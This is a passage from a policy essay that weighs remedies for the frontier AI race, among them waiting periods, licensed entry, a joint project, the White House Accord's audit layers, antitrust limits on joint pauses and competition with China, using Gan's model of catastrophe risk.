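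The developer could keep training the model in the meantime. annawang considered pausing training too, but thought that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing, and that better algorithms would accumulate and allow a sudden jump when training resumed. The short halibut season had the same problem, since people prepare for the opening while they wait.

Two recent estimates suggest that the delay from a waiting period would be modest. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones: an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

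| Waiting period | AI researcher (Lifland) | White-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The delay is so short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The total delay is still longer than one waiting period, because developers must build each new model with older AI assistants, which makes that model late too. Both estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

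Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about four months. Halving the research share in Gan's main example also lengthens the takeoff by about four months, and it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent. The two kinds of delay differ, so this is only a rough guide to what a wait might achieve.

A waiting period could also change the odds, depending on which models it covered. Suppose a leader finishes a model on day 0 and a follower finishes an equally good one on day 90. If both have to wait 60 days, the leader can use its model from day 60 and the follower from day 150, so the gap stays at 90 days. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, the follower can use its model from day 90, and the gap shrinks to 30 days. The second version makes being first less valuable, but a leader would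 be less willing to accept it.

### Licensed entry

A government could instead let only a few companies build frontier systems. When fisheries limited licences in this way, licence holders bought bigger engines and kept competing. Licensed AI developers could do much the same by buying better chips and hiring more researchers.

The number of racers may still matter. With two developers in Gan's model, each will wait another month if a month's delay by everyone lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.05. The threshold rises to 0.083 with three developers and 0.106 with four, so developers wait more readily when there are fewer of them. Polborn's model implies nearly the opposite, because races in that model are usually most reckless between two rivals. A licensing authority would need to know which model was closer to the truth before treating a smaller field as safer.

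It would also have to keep unlicensed developers out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes doing this by controlling the supply of chips. Countries would regulate their own developers according to how much computing power they used, requiring advance approval and reports from data centres. An international agency would certify each country's system, and a country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This resembles the arrangement that lets countries have civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. The import ban would constrain a country less if it could make good enough chips itself, and would not constrain a developer that had already stockpiled them.

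### One joint project

Unitization ended the race in an oil field by replacing the separate operators with one. If there were only one AI developer, the hurdle in Gan's formula would fall to the discount rate, as it would under the common rule. That developer would have no rival to beat, and no other developer would bear part of the danger.

The same 2025 proposal includes a joint project of this kind, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership. If a rival stayed outside, there would be two racers instead of one, and the risk in Gan's model would be 53 percent. That is still better than the 75 percent for three racers, but pooling loses most of its value if one strong competitor refuses to join.

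Members would also have to trust whoever ran the project. An oil operator cannot use the oil to overpower the other owners, who can sue for their percentage. But in an AI project, the country hosting the data centres could keep the system for itself even if all members owned equal shares.

Developers could pool their findings without merging. Gan works out an ideal case in which every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about capability. Nobody can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research also speeds up all the others, so each feels the full effect of the danger it adds, and the hazard externality disappears too. The developers slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without anyone limiting their research.

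Real publication would fall short of this. Findings published a few months late would still give their discoverers a head start, and companies could hold back their best results. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read everything and publish nothing. A leader would have to give up its whole advantage to take part, so a rule of immediate publication would be at least as hard to enforce as a speed limit.

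### The employees' letter

None of these remedies would work unless the parties could check on one another. The tools that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for in July 2026 could help with those checks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean influencing when AI systems above a certain level of capability appear, in one country or worldwide.

Axios reports that, according to Altman, OpenAI itself helped shape the wording of the request. The request was easier to support than a limit because it did not affect anyone's chances in the race. For the same reason, granting it would not slow anyone down until governments or companies agreed on a rule that used the tools.

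### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight: each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and make an independent committee of its board responsible for the results. The accord includes no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

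The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan treats it as a way to increase safety work and examines how much that could achieve while the race continues. In the main example, if all the developers had to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent by diverting computing power from their customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1 percent.

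Similarly, if audits make safety research more productive, developers respond by racing faster, which offsets some of the added safety. If each month of research yielded 25 percent more knowledge and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

The developers in Gan's model ignore the revenue they would lose by turning customers away, so the model probably exaggerates how much capability research real companies would add. It also leaves out what auditors might do directly, such as finding a dangerous flaw before a company uses an AI model. In any case, a fall of more than 20 percentage points would make the race considerably safer, but under the accord companies would have as much reason to hurry as before.

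### Amodei's plan and its critics

Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord by calling for legislation that would slow development. Besides observing the waiting period, companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and submit to tests by government agencies or licensed organizations. The government could block a training run, or the use of a model inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. States could pass stricter laws, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

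Anthropic has also taken some steps alone. It will wait 14 days before using a model that advances the frontier to improve later ones, and Amodei said this period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has delayed a training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that this delay alone puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

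David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. This criticism fits some parts of the plan better than others. Compulsory audits and tests cost a small company proportionately more than a large one, and a licence would protect companies that already had one. A waiting period that applied only to models ahead of the frontier would mostly hold back the leaders. Whatever its supporters' motives, we can check such a rule for bias by asking whom it would slow down.

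Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, approaches the same conflict of interest from the other side. He agrees that competition for money makes the dangers worse and wants regulation, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive offered to set the terms. His objection to letting the industry police itself applies more strongly to the accord than to the November plan, which would give the decisions to government.

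Other critics think the plan is far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He writes that Amodei's 14-day wait would slow the car to about 85, but that the driver needs to stop. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. If so, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days.

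Amodei defends the strategy behind the plan by arguing that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that staying in the lead also makes the others race harder, and that by Amodei's own account a company can still spread good practices from second place. Gan estimates that one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, which gives Anthropic some excuse for not slowing down alone. But a quarter of a large reduction in risk is worth having, and the excuse is weaker for the company with the most room to slow down.

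### Antitrust limits on joint restraint

If one company achieves little by slowing down by itself, companies might agree to slow down together. In September 2026, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for them to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. American competition law makes this risky, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product looks like a cartel's agreement to limit supply.

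Nicholas Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering any benefits. A contract in which AI companies promised to pause whenever one of their models failed a safety test could fall into this second group, even if all the companies acted in good faith.

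The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead considers four versions that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable |
| Each company separately promises a shared auditor to pause if any company's model fails | Uncertain, though independent and objective tests would help |
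| A law requires all of them to pause | None |

Anthropic's 14-day wait is its own decision, so it belongs in the top row. The framework that the New York State Assembly published would probably be a contract. Felstead notes that OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it could also cause trouble, because the rival would presumably have to agree to the help.

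The existing National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers limited help. It tells courts to weigh the benefits of joint research ventures, and companies that register a venture can limit any damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. The act would probably cover joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict what the members sell, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be quicker, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the one that four consumers brought in September.

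The accord avoids some of this difficulty because it does not limit speed, although its signatories' regular meetings on safety standards might still raise antitrust questions. An effective speed limit would have to be set or protected by legislation. Gan's model implies the same for a different reason, since companies would not keep a voluntary pledge on speed even if the law allowed one.

### Rivals abroad

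An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and this limits how long American companies could safely wait. In Gan's main example, a common rule that can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 47 percent at best. Without a deadline, the rule could lower it to 6 percent. The open-weight Chinese models released in 2026 were five to eight months behind the best American ones.

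Amodei thinks the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He would protect that lead with chip export controls while seeking agreement with China on safety. A delay of four months would fit within that lead. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and use the time to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

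The two men disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a few months are enough, a domestic waiting period could provide them. If the research takes years, the common rule has to include China, and each government would need to see enough of the other's data centres to know that the other was complying.
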